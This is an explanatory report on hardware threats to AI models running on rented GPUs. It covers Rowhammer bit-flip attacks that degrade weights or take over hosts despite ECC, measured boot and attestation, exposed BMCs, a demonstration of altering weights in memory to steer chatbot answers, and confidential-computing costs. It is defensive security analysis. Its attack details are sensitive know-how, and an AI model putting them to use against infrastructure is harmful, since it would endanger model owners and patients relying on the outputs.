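
A weight of 0.5 has *e* = 14, or 01110 in binary, and *f* = 0. A single flip can have very different effects:

| Bit that flips | New value | Change |
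|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | 0.1% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | Sign reversed |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 2 times larger |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 65,536 times larger |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the value by 2^16. Most weights in a trained model are well below 1, so this bit is nearly always 0 and vulnerable to such a flip. The resulting weight dominates every sum it enters, and the error spreads through the later layers.

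### How error correction works, and what it costs

ECC (error-correcting code) adds check bits to the data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the hardware identifies it from the groups that no longer match their check bits and flips it back. Two flips produce a mismatch that fits no single bit, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and reports the error as corrected.

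NVIDIA does not publish its ECC scheme. *GPUThor* concluded from experiments that NVIDIA's workstation cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. That is 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. ECC can also slow these cards by up to 10%, so an operator might need up to about 11% more cards to do the same work.

### GPUHammer: damaged models

Rowhammer is harder to carry out on GPUs than on CPUs because NVIDIA does not disclose how addresses map to memory rows, and GPU memory takes several times longer to respond and refreshes more often. In 2025, three University of Toronto researchers overcame these obstacles on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With ECC off, they produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked.

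Lin and colleagues induced eight bit flips and tested their effect on five well-known image classifiers, including ResNet50 and VGG16. A single flip in the top exponent bit of one weight reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 56% to 80%. The attacker needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU, but had to share the GPU with the victim, for example by taking turns on it, and get the victim's weights stored where a bit would flip.

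The hospital in the example rents all eight of its GPUs, so this attack would have to come from a program inside its own account. The hospital would also probably notice if a model lost most of its accuracy. A subtler change that affected only a few kinds of scan would worry a hospital more, but the experiment did not show one.

### GPUBreach: control of the whole machine

The next attack, published in 2026 by a larger team from the same university, targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A GPU keeps these tables in its memory to record which areas each program may use. The team flipped bits to corrupt its own program's page table. The program could then rewrite its limits and read or change anything in the GPU's memory. The team used this access to copy secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and weights from a language model.

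It also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for machine learning. The accuracy of the models tested fell from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the model against its published hash would not have detected the attack, because the attackers had not altered the model.

The team then used the GPU to take over the host. The NVIDIA driver, which runs on the CPU with full privileges, trusted some data that the GPU was allowed to write. The team corrupted this data and gained full administrator (root) rights on the server, even with the IOMMU on. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) adds that the team confirmed the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. NVIDIA could correct that flaw with a software update, but not the weak memory cells that made the attack possible.

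The team demonstrated all this on an A6000 with ECC off. They also found this setting in commercial use, at two cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They didn't name the providers, in order to protect the providers' customers.

Two other teams published similar attacks in 2026. GDDRHammer came from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, according to TechSpot, and GeForge came from a third group. Both attacks corrupted page tables, at different levels, and reached the host's memory. The Hacker News (2026) considers GPUBreach more potent because it gives full control of the host, while the other two took over the host only with the IOMMU off. But on an A6000, GDDRHammer produced about 758 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 45 for GPUBreach and 18 for GeForge. Because three teams reached similar results, there is little doubt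 that the problem is real.

Until then, ECC would have stopped all of these attacks, since bit flips were so rare that two almost never occurred in the same 16 bytes.

### GPUThor: what happens with ECC on

In August 2026 the Toronto researchers published a much stronger attack. GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows that cause damage and spends fewer of them on evading the memory's built-in defences. The team attacked four banks on each of four workstation cards, all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation:

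| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes | Attacked with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | No |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | No |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | No |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | Yes |

These rates approach those of the best attacks on CPU memory. With ECC off, the team took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes to find a usable flip and corrupt the page tables on each of the four cards. The GPUHammer method took from 7 minutes to almost 22 hours.

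Press accounts differ on which cards allowed a takeover with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a full takeover of the host on all four cards, whereas a headline in The Hacker News (2026) names only the A6000. The paper supports the headline. The researchers owned the A6000 but rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to enable ECC. On those three they showed double flips, and on the A5000 triple flips as well, none of which this kind of ECC could repair. This is good evidence that the three cards are vulnerable, but the researchers did not demonstrate a takeover on them with ECC on.

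On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Using published repair times for cloud servers, the researchers estimated that an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also has a limited number of spare memory rows to replace damaged ones. One bank ran out of spares within 18 hours and the card flagged itself as defective, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a free replacement.

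The team took over the host in two ways. In one, three bits flipped together, and ECC treated this as a single-bit error, altered a fourth bit and let the program continue. This worked even with the IOMMU on. In the other, the GPU detected a double flip but kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them, and the attack on the host took less than one millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this second method, which worked only with the IOMMU off, a setting the paper describes as common on Ubuntu.

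Finding a suitable set of flips without triggering an error took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The attacker would need to run programs on the same physical card throughout. The team tested only one A6000, found only one usable triple flip on it, and assumed that nobody else was using the card. Memory chips vary considerably, so another A6000 might be easier or harder to attack.

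A fault monitor like the one ETSI recommends could help during those four days. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a warning sign, and NVIDIA's tools already count these errors. But the researchers found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. It also records a triple flip as a successful correction. The hospital's provider would have to raise the alarm early, based on the pattern of errors, rather than waiting for a crash.

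### NVIDIA's replies

NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025), issued in July after GPUHammer, calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue". According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC and said the risk varies with the memory, the platform and its settings. The advice covered many products besides the one card the researchers had attacked, and ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* lists server GPUs from six generations, including the A100, H100 and B200.

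This was sound advice in 2025, but ECC alone no longer gives complete protection. NVIDIA published a second notice in August 2026, which OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises as recommending that users keep ECC and the IOMMU on, watch the error records and restrict untrusted programs. Each of these makes the attack harder. With the IOMMU on, for example, an attacker on the A6000 could have used only the one triple flip, not the 26 double flips. Restricting untrusted programs is of little use to a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers, because it has to run their programs.

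OSG (2026), an organisation that supports shared computing for research, notes that the problem has no CVE, the catalogue number companies use to track security flaws. A provider that checks its machines only against CVE lists could easily miss it.

NVIDIA could probably close one of the two routes on existing cards by stopping programs sooner after a double flip. Blocking the triple flip requires stronger hardware. *GPUThor* lists several options, including codes that can repair more errors at once, memory that counts how often each row is used, and memory controllers that limit that use. Only chip and memory makers can add these, mostly to future products. Stronger codes would also use more memory and run slower than the present ones.

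### What is known about data-centre cards

The largest models run mainly on cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR. Neither the Toronto team nor the other two showed an attack on these cards. The GPUThor researchers tested one HBM card, an A30, and found no bit flips. They also found none on several newer GDDR cards or on two other Ampere models, the A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile, so a card's generation alone does not show whether it is vulnerable. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA made a similar point about the study's HBM and GDDR6X cards in its second notice.

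This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test on each of these cards covered 1 GB of memory and used access patterns the team had developed for other hardware. HBM cells can also flip. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2, an older type, began to flip at around 20,000 accesses, not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that the GPUThor team measured on its four vulnerable cards. Those tests used special equipment to control the memory directly, whereas an attacker on a GPU also has to get past its defences.

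The A100 and later server cards can confine a detected error to the program it affects, which would make it harder for one tenant to crash everyone else's work. The newest memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, also correct errors inside the memory chip. ITdaily infers that newer cards currently appear immune. But *GPUThor* cautions that researchers have already defeated similar correction in CPU memory, and that three bit flips at once could still go unnoticed on the A100 and its successors.

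The hospital therefore faces a demonstrated Rowhammer attack if its eight GPUs are A6000s, but not if they are H100s. With A6000s, the provider's settings matter a great deal.

### Who should turn on a safeguard that is off by default?

At least four companies could share responsibility for the problem. Samsung made the memory cells that flip in the study's A6000. NVIDIA chose the memory and designed the error correction (ECC) and the driver. The cloud provider decides how to configure the cards it rents out, but according to Lin and colleagues, customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds can turn ECC off on their virtual machines.

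NVIDIA is right that Rowhammer affects the whole industry, but its customers cannot choose the memory on a card or change how ECC works, and only NVIDIA knows the details of both. It is therefore reasonable to expect NVIDIA to ship its cards with ECC on, explain the risks of turning it off, and make the next generation more resistant to Rowhammer.

For cards already in use, the cloud provider is in the best position to act. The GPUThor researchers knew they needed ECC but could not turn it on for their rented cards, and they had to tell the provider about the setting. A hospital without such experts might never ask. Providers also have an incentive to leave ECC off, because it makes cards slightly slower and reduces their usable memory, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on customers. A provider that lets customers choose should keep ECC on by default and should not let one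 customer turn it off on a shared card.

The rules give the hospital only limited help. A platform could arguably conform to ETSI's specification with ECC off, although an assessor might object that a GPU whose memory other programs can alter does not keep models intact during processing. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. It will require manufacturers to supply products with secure default settings, so NVIDIA would have to justify leaving ECC off on a new card. But this duty, like the Act's duty to provide updates, will generally not help with cards already sold. In the meantime, the hospital can ask its provider to specify the GPU model in the contract and to keep ECC and the IOMMU on.

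## How can anyone tell that a machine started with the right firmware?

A hospital that rents a server cannot open the case and read its firmware chips. A checking program on the server is not enough either, because altered firmware can give it false answers. Two start-up techniques address this, and a server can use both. Secure boot blocks unsigned components. Measured boot lets every component run but records its hash, so that someone else can later check what ran.

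### How an AI server starts

1. The baseboard management controller (BMC), the small separate computer for remote administration, starts as soon as the server has mains power. It runs its own firmware and can switch on the rest of the machine.
2. The CPU runs its initial boot code, which checks the start-up firmware on the motherboard.
3. The firmware sets up the memory and devices, then checks the boot loader, a short program that loads the operating system.
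4. The boot loader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.
5. The kernel checks and loads the driver for the accelerators.

Each GPU goes through a similar sequence. Its boot code checks the firmware stored on the card. On recent NVIDIA cards, the driver later supplies more firmware, which the card checks before running it.

The name "Secure Boot" causes some confusion because the PC and server setting with that name begins at step 3, when the firmware checks the boot loader. A separate processor feature, which the server maker has to enable, checks the firmware itself at step 2. ETSI's 2023 report describes a chain that begins with tamper-resistant code and covers firmware, operating system and software. The 2026 specification requires only "a secure boot mechanism" and does not list the components it must check, so a supplier could argue that the Secure Boot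 setting is enough.

Secure boot also gives an outsider no evidence of what the machine started. It accepts any version with a valid signature, including old ones, unless they are on a list of forbidden software. If an intruder replaces the server's kernel with an old signed version that isn't on the list, the machine starts normally. Measured boot would record a different hash, but it would not stop the machine from starting, and the record is useful only if someone checks it.

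ETSI requires secure boot but not remote attestation, in which a machine proves to an outsider what it has started. In 2023 ETSI recommended in its main text that platforms support remote attestation. In 2026 it mentions attestation in the main text only as part of an example and leaves the recommendation to an advisory annex. A conforming platform may therefore give the hospital no way to check what the machine has started.

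### Why a later component cannot erase an earlier entry

Measured boot stores its results in a register inside the root of trust, often a security chip on the motherboard called a TPM. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only submit the hash of a component, which the chip combines with what is already there:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

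For example, suppose a toy hash H gives the remainder after dividing a number by 97, and the genuine firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes 12, 34 and 56. An attacker has replaced the firmware with a version whose hash is 13.

| Stage | Genuine start | Start with altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware recorded | H(0012) = 12 | H(0013) = 13 |
| Boot loader recorded | H(1234) = 70 | H(1334) = 73 |
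| Kernel recorded | H(7056) = 72 | H(7356) = 81 |

The initial boot code records the firmware before running it, so the register already holds 13 when the altered firmware takes control. The firmware can then submit false hashes. For example, it could load a malicious kernel and report the genuine kernel's hash, 56. But the register would still end at 81, and anyone expecting 72 would know something was wrong.

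To hide, the attacker would have to find an extra entry that moves the register from 81 to 72. This is easy with the toy hash. Submitting 23 would work, because H(8123) = 72. With SHA-256, a standard hash function that TPMs support, the attacker would need around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The scheme does depend on the first step. An attacker who controlled the initial boot code could record 12 for the altered firmware.

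The machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes, because the single final value does not show which component was wrong. A checker can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the register. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because any change to it would produce a mismatch.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the medical software company delivers its model in encrypted form and keeps the key until the server has shown what it started.

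1. The company sends the server a fresh random number. Without it, an intruder could replay a report that the server had made before the intrusion.
2. The root of trust signs a report containing this number, the register's value and a public key that the server has just created: report = Sign(random number || register value || public key).
3. The company checks the signature, using a certificate from the chip's maker. It then checks the random number and compares the recorded hashes with reference values, the hashes that genuine components should have.
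4. If everything matches, the company encrypts the model's key with the server's public key and sends it.

A compromised server could forward the challenge to a clean machine and present that machine's report as its own. But because the report contains the clean machine's public key, the server would receive a model key that only the clean machine could decrypt.

In the confidential containers NVIDIA describes, an attestation service checks the hardware's evidence before releasing a model's decryption keys. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes the same check for administrators' login credentials, because a compromised server can capture them even if the company has carefully verified the person logging in.

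The hospital's server produces nine sets of measurements, since the host and each GPU record their own start-up. Several companies have to contribute:

| What attestation needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Signing key and its certificate | Maker of the CPU, security chip or accelerator |
| Reference values for start-up firmware | Server or board maker, which ships the final version |
| Reference values for boot loader and kernel | Operating-system vendor |
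| Reference values for GPU firmware and driver | Accelerator maker |
| Access to the root of trust | Cloud provider |
| Random number, comparison and decision | Whoever holds the secret, or a service it chooses |

The weak point is the reference values that a machine's measurements are compared with. A firmware company such as AMI cannot publish a final hash, because board makers adapt its code, and some recorded values also change with a server's settings. ETSI describes how a platform records and reports measurements, but does not say who must publish the reference values. EN 304 223 does require published hashes for models, so the hospital may find it easier to identify the model than the firmware beneath it.

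Without published values, a customer can record the firmware hashes of a new server and watch for changes, but this misses any tampering before the first recording. The cloud provider could also supply the values, but then the customer would be relying on the company it wanted to check.

### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

Attestation across many devices works only if they use common formats. SPDM, a protocol from the standards group DMTF, lets one component in a server request another's certificate and signed measurements, again sending a random number with the request. For example, the host or the BMC can request them from a GPU or network card.

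DICE, a technique from the Trusted Computing Group, builds the measurement into a device's keys. The first code to run computes a new secret from the chip's own secret and the hash of the next component, roughly

next secret = F(chip secret, H(next component))

It then hides the chip's secret until the next restart. Altered firmware receives a different secret, so it cannot use the genuine version's keys.

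NVIDIA's attestation documents for its network products refer to both, and to CoRIM, an internet standards format for publishing reference values. A shared format makes the values easier to use, but each maker still has to publish them and keep them up to date.

Caliptra is an attempt to share the hardware too. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as an open-source root of trust for other companies to build into their chips, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. The project publishes the specification, circuit design and firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the group that hosts the project, lists CPUs, GPUs and solid-state disks among its targets. Anyone can contribute, but major technical decisions need the votes of three of the four founding companies.

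CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the Caliptra hardware design in October 2025. Microsoft reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0, though as a founder it has an interest in saying so. A buyer still has to ask whether a particular chip contains Caliptra, since a design can take years to reach a product. Open publication lets outsiders look for mistakes in the design, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists the firmware company AMI and the BMC chip makers ASPEED and Nuvoton as community members. BMC chips badly need better protection.

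### The computer beneath the server

Administrators of a large data centre would struggle to manage its servers without baseboard management controllers (BMCs). But an intruder who takes over a BMC gains the same control of the server as an administrator, and security software on the server monitors only the layer above the BMC. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that the controllers often run outside normal security monitoring.

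Two surveys in 2026 found many baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on the open internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the company Lava found 36,872, of which 24,650 returned data derived from a password before login. An attacker can test guesses against this data on other machines without causing any failed logins. Lava judged that the passwords behind about a third of the captured data could be recovered using public word lists or predictable factory formats. Even unique factory passwords can be weak. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, and eight GPUs could try every combination in an estimated one hour.

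HD Moore of the security company runZero found about 51,000 controllers, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. Moore scanned the internet directly as well as using the search engine that Lava relied on, which may explain the higher total. The two surveys agree closely on how many controllers gave out password data. Moore also presented 123 flaws affecting eight vendors, most of them without a fix at the time. These flaws raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an attacker could easily break into from 12% to about a third. The internal network figures came from runZero's customers, so they may not represent data centres in general.

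Some of this exposure is accidental, because in many servers the BMC and the host share a network socket, and after a reset the BMC can pick up an address on the wrong network. The password weakness, which researchers have known about since 2013, is harder to remove because it is part of a management protocol from 2004. In its 2023 report, ETSI recommended separating the management network from the one that carries customers' data, which would protect most of these controllers from outsiders. ETSI left this advice out of the 2026 specification.

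A compromised BMC is also a danger to the server's next customer. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, showed that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a rented server when it passed from one customer to the next. The hospital could receive such a server even if it is the only customer using it. The host and GPU measurements might all be correct even when the BMC is compromised, so the provider needs to check the BMC's firmware separately between customers.

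### Eclypsium's demonstration on an NVIDIA platform

In October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of what access at this level can do to a model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), on the company's website, describes it as joint work with NVIDIA. The researchers changed a model's weights in memory while it was in use to steer its answers. Scripps News's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that they made the model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and tell a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

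This is closer to what the hospital should fear than the easily noticed damage from GPUHammer. But the attack worked only if certain protections were off and the attacker had network access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that handles traffic and storage for the server. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block the attack.

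Two outside experts consulted by CNN found the work credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered it fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device reads and writes the host's memory directly. There is little dispute about the mechanism, but it is harder to establish how many operators leave the protections off. The GPUThor researchers described running with the IOMMU off as common on Ubuntu, which suggests that the condition is plausible.

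Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells firmware and hardware monitoring, and in December 2025 it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Some of its warnings are also about what could happen. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the company's report as saying that a subtle change "could" lead a model to write insecure code.

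Secure and measured boot would not have detected this change, since it came after start-up. But if the attacker had installed altered firmware on the DPU, the DPU's own measurements could have revealed it. Where measurements include security settings, a customer could also refuse to send a key to a server with its memory protection off.

### Updates, old versions and recovery

The maker of a device signs each firmware update, and the device should check the signature before installing it. This check has failed on Supermicro's BMCs. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami* describes two flaws that let attackers install malicious firmware that still passed the signature check. In one case, the check used a table inside the update to find the signed parts, and attackers could supply their own table. This flaw let attackers bypass a fix that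 Supermicro had released in January 2025. Supermicro corrected both flaws, but in January 2026 Binarly, another firmware security company, announced two more with the same effect.

Even a perfect signature check accepts an old version with a known flaw, because the maker's signature on it is still valid. To prevent such a rollback, a device can store a minimum version number that only ever goes up, and install an update only if

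version of the update ≥ stored minimum

If the maker fixes a serious flaw in version 8, it can raise the minimum version to 8, and the device will then permanently reject version 7. But the operator then can't return to version 7 if version 8 crashes the server. Makers therefore have reason to raise the minimum only for security fixes, and to wait until the new version has proved reliable. ETSI's specification does not mention rollback.

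Recovery needs something that still works when the ordinary firmware does not. ETSI recommends a "minimal system", a small set of code that can return the platform to a known state after anything short of physical destruction, and recommends using the BMC for it. An administrator would start the recovery from the platform's management software.

Recovering firmware through the BMC is convenient because the BMC runs even when the host cannot start. But it is a poor choice if an attacker controls the BMC, because the attacker could use it to reinstall altered firmware and report a successful recovery. A provider that follows ETSI's advice should at least give the BMC its own root of trust and a recovery copy that its normal firmware cannot change. Caliptra also supports what Microsoft calls "streaming boot", in which a chip receives its firmware from another component during start-up. This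 helps when the chip's own stored copy is damaged, and the root of trust can check the replacement before running it.

### Genuine firmware can still have flaws

A correct measurement identifies the software that started, but it does not show that the software is safe. The EDK II flaw of October 2026 had been in genuine, signed firmware for 16 years. A server with that firmware would have passed secure boot, and its hashes would have matched the maker's reference values.

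Attestation is still useful after somebody discovers such a flaw. A signed report shows which firmware version a server started, so the hospital doesn't have to take its provider's word that the server has the corrected one. The software company can remove the old version from its list of accepted values and stop sending keys to servers that still run it. If it does this immediately, hospitals may lose their diagnostic model until their providers install the update, but until it does, patients' scans pass through machines with a known flaw. The contract should specify how long the old version remains acceptable and who can shorten that period when attacks begin.

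## Can a model be kept secret from whoever operates the machine?

Attestation helps the medical software company decide which servers may receive its model key. Confidential computing is meant to let the cloud provider run the model without being able to read it. Current hardware protects the model fairly well against software-only attacks if the firmware is up to date, but not against somebody who can open the server and put a cheap circuit board under a memory module.

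### From the model's owner to a rented GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine from the host, meaning the server's own operating system and the software that runs virtual machines. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program, called an "enclave". In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's software cannot obtain. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends a virtual machine's protection to the GPU.

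If the hospital's server has such a processor and such GPUs, the model reaches them in six steps:

1. The software company encrypts the weights with a model key and uploads them to the provider's storage. The provider can copy the file but cannot read it.
2. The provider's software starts a protected virtual machine from an image that the software company has prepared.
3. The CPU and GPUs attest to what they are running, and a verifier checks their reports.
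4. If the reports are acceptable, a key broker, the service that holds the model key, sends the key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine fetches the model and decrypts it inside the TEE.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again to send them over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU decrypts them on arrival.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the components needed to keep a model secret from the machine's operator. It assigns tasks to components rather than companies, so the last column below is partly an inference.

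| Step | Components | Providers it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Store the encrypted model | File store or encrypted disk | Software company for the encryption, cloud provider for the storage |
| Start the virtual machine | CPU, firmware, host Linux, launch software | Intel or AMD, server and firmware makers, open-source projects, cloud provider |
| Attest | CPU, GPU, verifier | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, whoever runs the verifier |
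| Release the key | Key broker | Software company, or a service it chooses |
| Decrypt the model | Virtual machine image | Software company, and the vendor of the operating system inside |
| Transfer to the GPU | GPU in confidential mode, driver | NVIDIA |

These companies differ in their power over the model. The host's operating system can prevent the virtual machine from starting, but cannot read its contents if the TEE works. A design mistake by Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could expose the weights, as could a carelessly run key broker. If the cloud provider ran both the verifier and the key broker, it could approve any machine it liked, and the encryption would protect the model only from outsiders.

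The hospital has a separate worry because, in NVIDIA's design, the software company controls the virtual machine and its code handles patients' scans in readable form. The TEE hides the scans from the cloud provider but not from that code. NVIDIA does specify that monitoring data must contain no prompts, responses, keys or model data. For further assurance, the hospital could have an independent expert review the virtual machine image, then use attestation to confirm that the server runs the reviewed version.

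In ETSI's 2026 specification, the protected environment has two halves, one on the host and one on the accelerator. When an administrator requests an environment, the host's TEE measures and sets up its own half, has the accelerator's TEE do the same, and checks the measurement it returns. The two halves can then establish a key to encrypt the traffic between them.

That last step is optional and depends on the security policy in the administrator's request. If the administrator works for the cloud provider, the party the customer distrusts decides whether to encrypt the link. ETSI's main text only recommends protecting the link, and accepts isolation instead of encryption. Isolation keeps other programs away from the data, but it doesn't stop someone with a probe on the wires. ETSI's procedure also has no step in which the model's owner checks the result before releasing a key. The software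 company should therefore add that check itself and make an encrypted link one of its conditions for releasing the key.

### Tying a model to one device

A model key normally works on any machine that obtains it. ETSI recommends that platforms also be able to restrict decryption to one accelerator, using the card's hardware unique key (HUK). In the example procedure given by ETSI (2023), the platform's management software sends the model key over a secure connection to the accelerator's TEE, which encrypts it:

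stored key = E(HUK, model key)

Every card has a different hardware unique key (HUK), so a thief who copies the encrypted model and the stored key cannot use them on another card. This protection suits a model that runs on a small computer in a hospital's radiology department, where the software company cannot guard the hardware.

Binding, as ETSI describes it, stops people from moving a model to other hardware, but does not by itself hide the model from the operator of the right machine. When an application needs the model, the accelerator decrypts the model key and passes it to a decryption module on the host, which runs in the same container as the application. The key and the readable model are then in the host's memory, and whoever controls the host can copy both unless the container runs inside a TEE. Binding also creates work when a card fails, because the software company has to bind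 the key to the replacement.

For data centres, ETSI recommends three layers of keys. The host's HUK protects a key for each tenant, and the tenant's key protects the working keys that encrypt individual models and datasets. When the hospital's contract ends, the provider can destroy its tenant key. If no copies exist, nobody can then read the hospital's files on old disks, even if the provider forgot to erase them.

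### What changed from Hopper to Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, compared the H100 with its successor, Blackwell:

| Where the data are | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B100, B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
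| NVLink, the direct link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The NVLink change matters most for large models. If a model needs several H100s, the GPUs can keep data confidential only by exchanging it through the host, which is slow. Blackwell GPUs can exchange it directly over NVLink.

The evidence for encryption on Blackwell is stronger for NVLink than for memory. Chrapek and colleagues could not test Blackwell in confidential mode because no cloud company offered it when they wrote. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured encrypted NVLink traffic. They also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not measure the overhead of memory encryption. The H100's lack of memory encryption is hard to exploit in any case, because its memory is in the same package as the processor and has no socket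 where an attacker could insert a device.

### What does the protection cost?

Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. They ran each test twice, with the same disks, models and GPUs, and changed only whether the confidential features were on. Turning these features on slowed the system a little when they configured the software well, and a lot with some standard settings.

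The main reason is that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work:

added time per step = number of submissions × about 12 µs

In one test with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, each step took about 185 submissions, which were predicted to add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, close to the prediction. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many submissions into one. In a synthetic test, bundling all submissions reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

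Another program, SGLang, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput (the amount of text it generates per second) for a different reason. It normally copies each result back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. With a patch that moves the copying to a separate worker, the loss on a single GPU was mostly within measurement noise, although it reached 6.5% with long inputs.

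In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym found a larger performance loss than in the best B200 results. They rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and sent two language models a steady stream of requests. The paper reports throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as a share of the lower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive on average.

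| Study | Hardware and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, large model, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
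| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | 4–8% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, though they publish unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. Intel supported the work of Chrapek and colleagues. The two H100 studies used different models, host processors and cloud providers, so their disagreement has no single obvious cause. Wang and colleagues did not trace the source of the delays, and untuned software may explain their higher figures. They also tested with Secure Boot off. None of the three studies tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

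The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, it fell from about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (word fragments) to low single digits for answers of 2,048. A hospital whose model writes two-line findings should expect a loss closer to 14% if the model needs all eight GPUs. Protection also makes loading a model much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from CPU to GPU with protection and 51.6 GB without it, so 100 GB of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. This delay matters mainly for servers that often switch between models.

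A small model with few users may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 inside TDX and SGX on ordinary Intel processors and lost less than 10% of throughput when the work stayed on one processor chip. Under light loads, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much for the same amount of text.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on a single H100 and then testing with real traffic. That is a sensible starting point for the hospital, and a much larger performance loss would suggest a software problem. The need for extra capacity is therefore rarely a good reason to do without a TEE. It is harder to determine whether the TEE keeps the operator out.

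### When the host attacks with software

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed on the assumption that the host may be malicious, so both companies treat a successful software attack by the host as a flaw to fix. Researchers found several such flaws in SEV-SNP in 2026.

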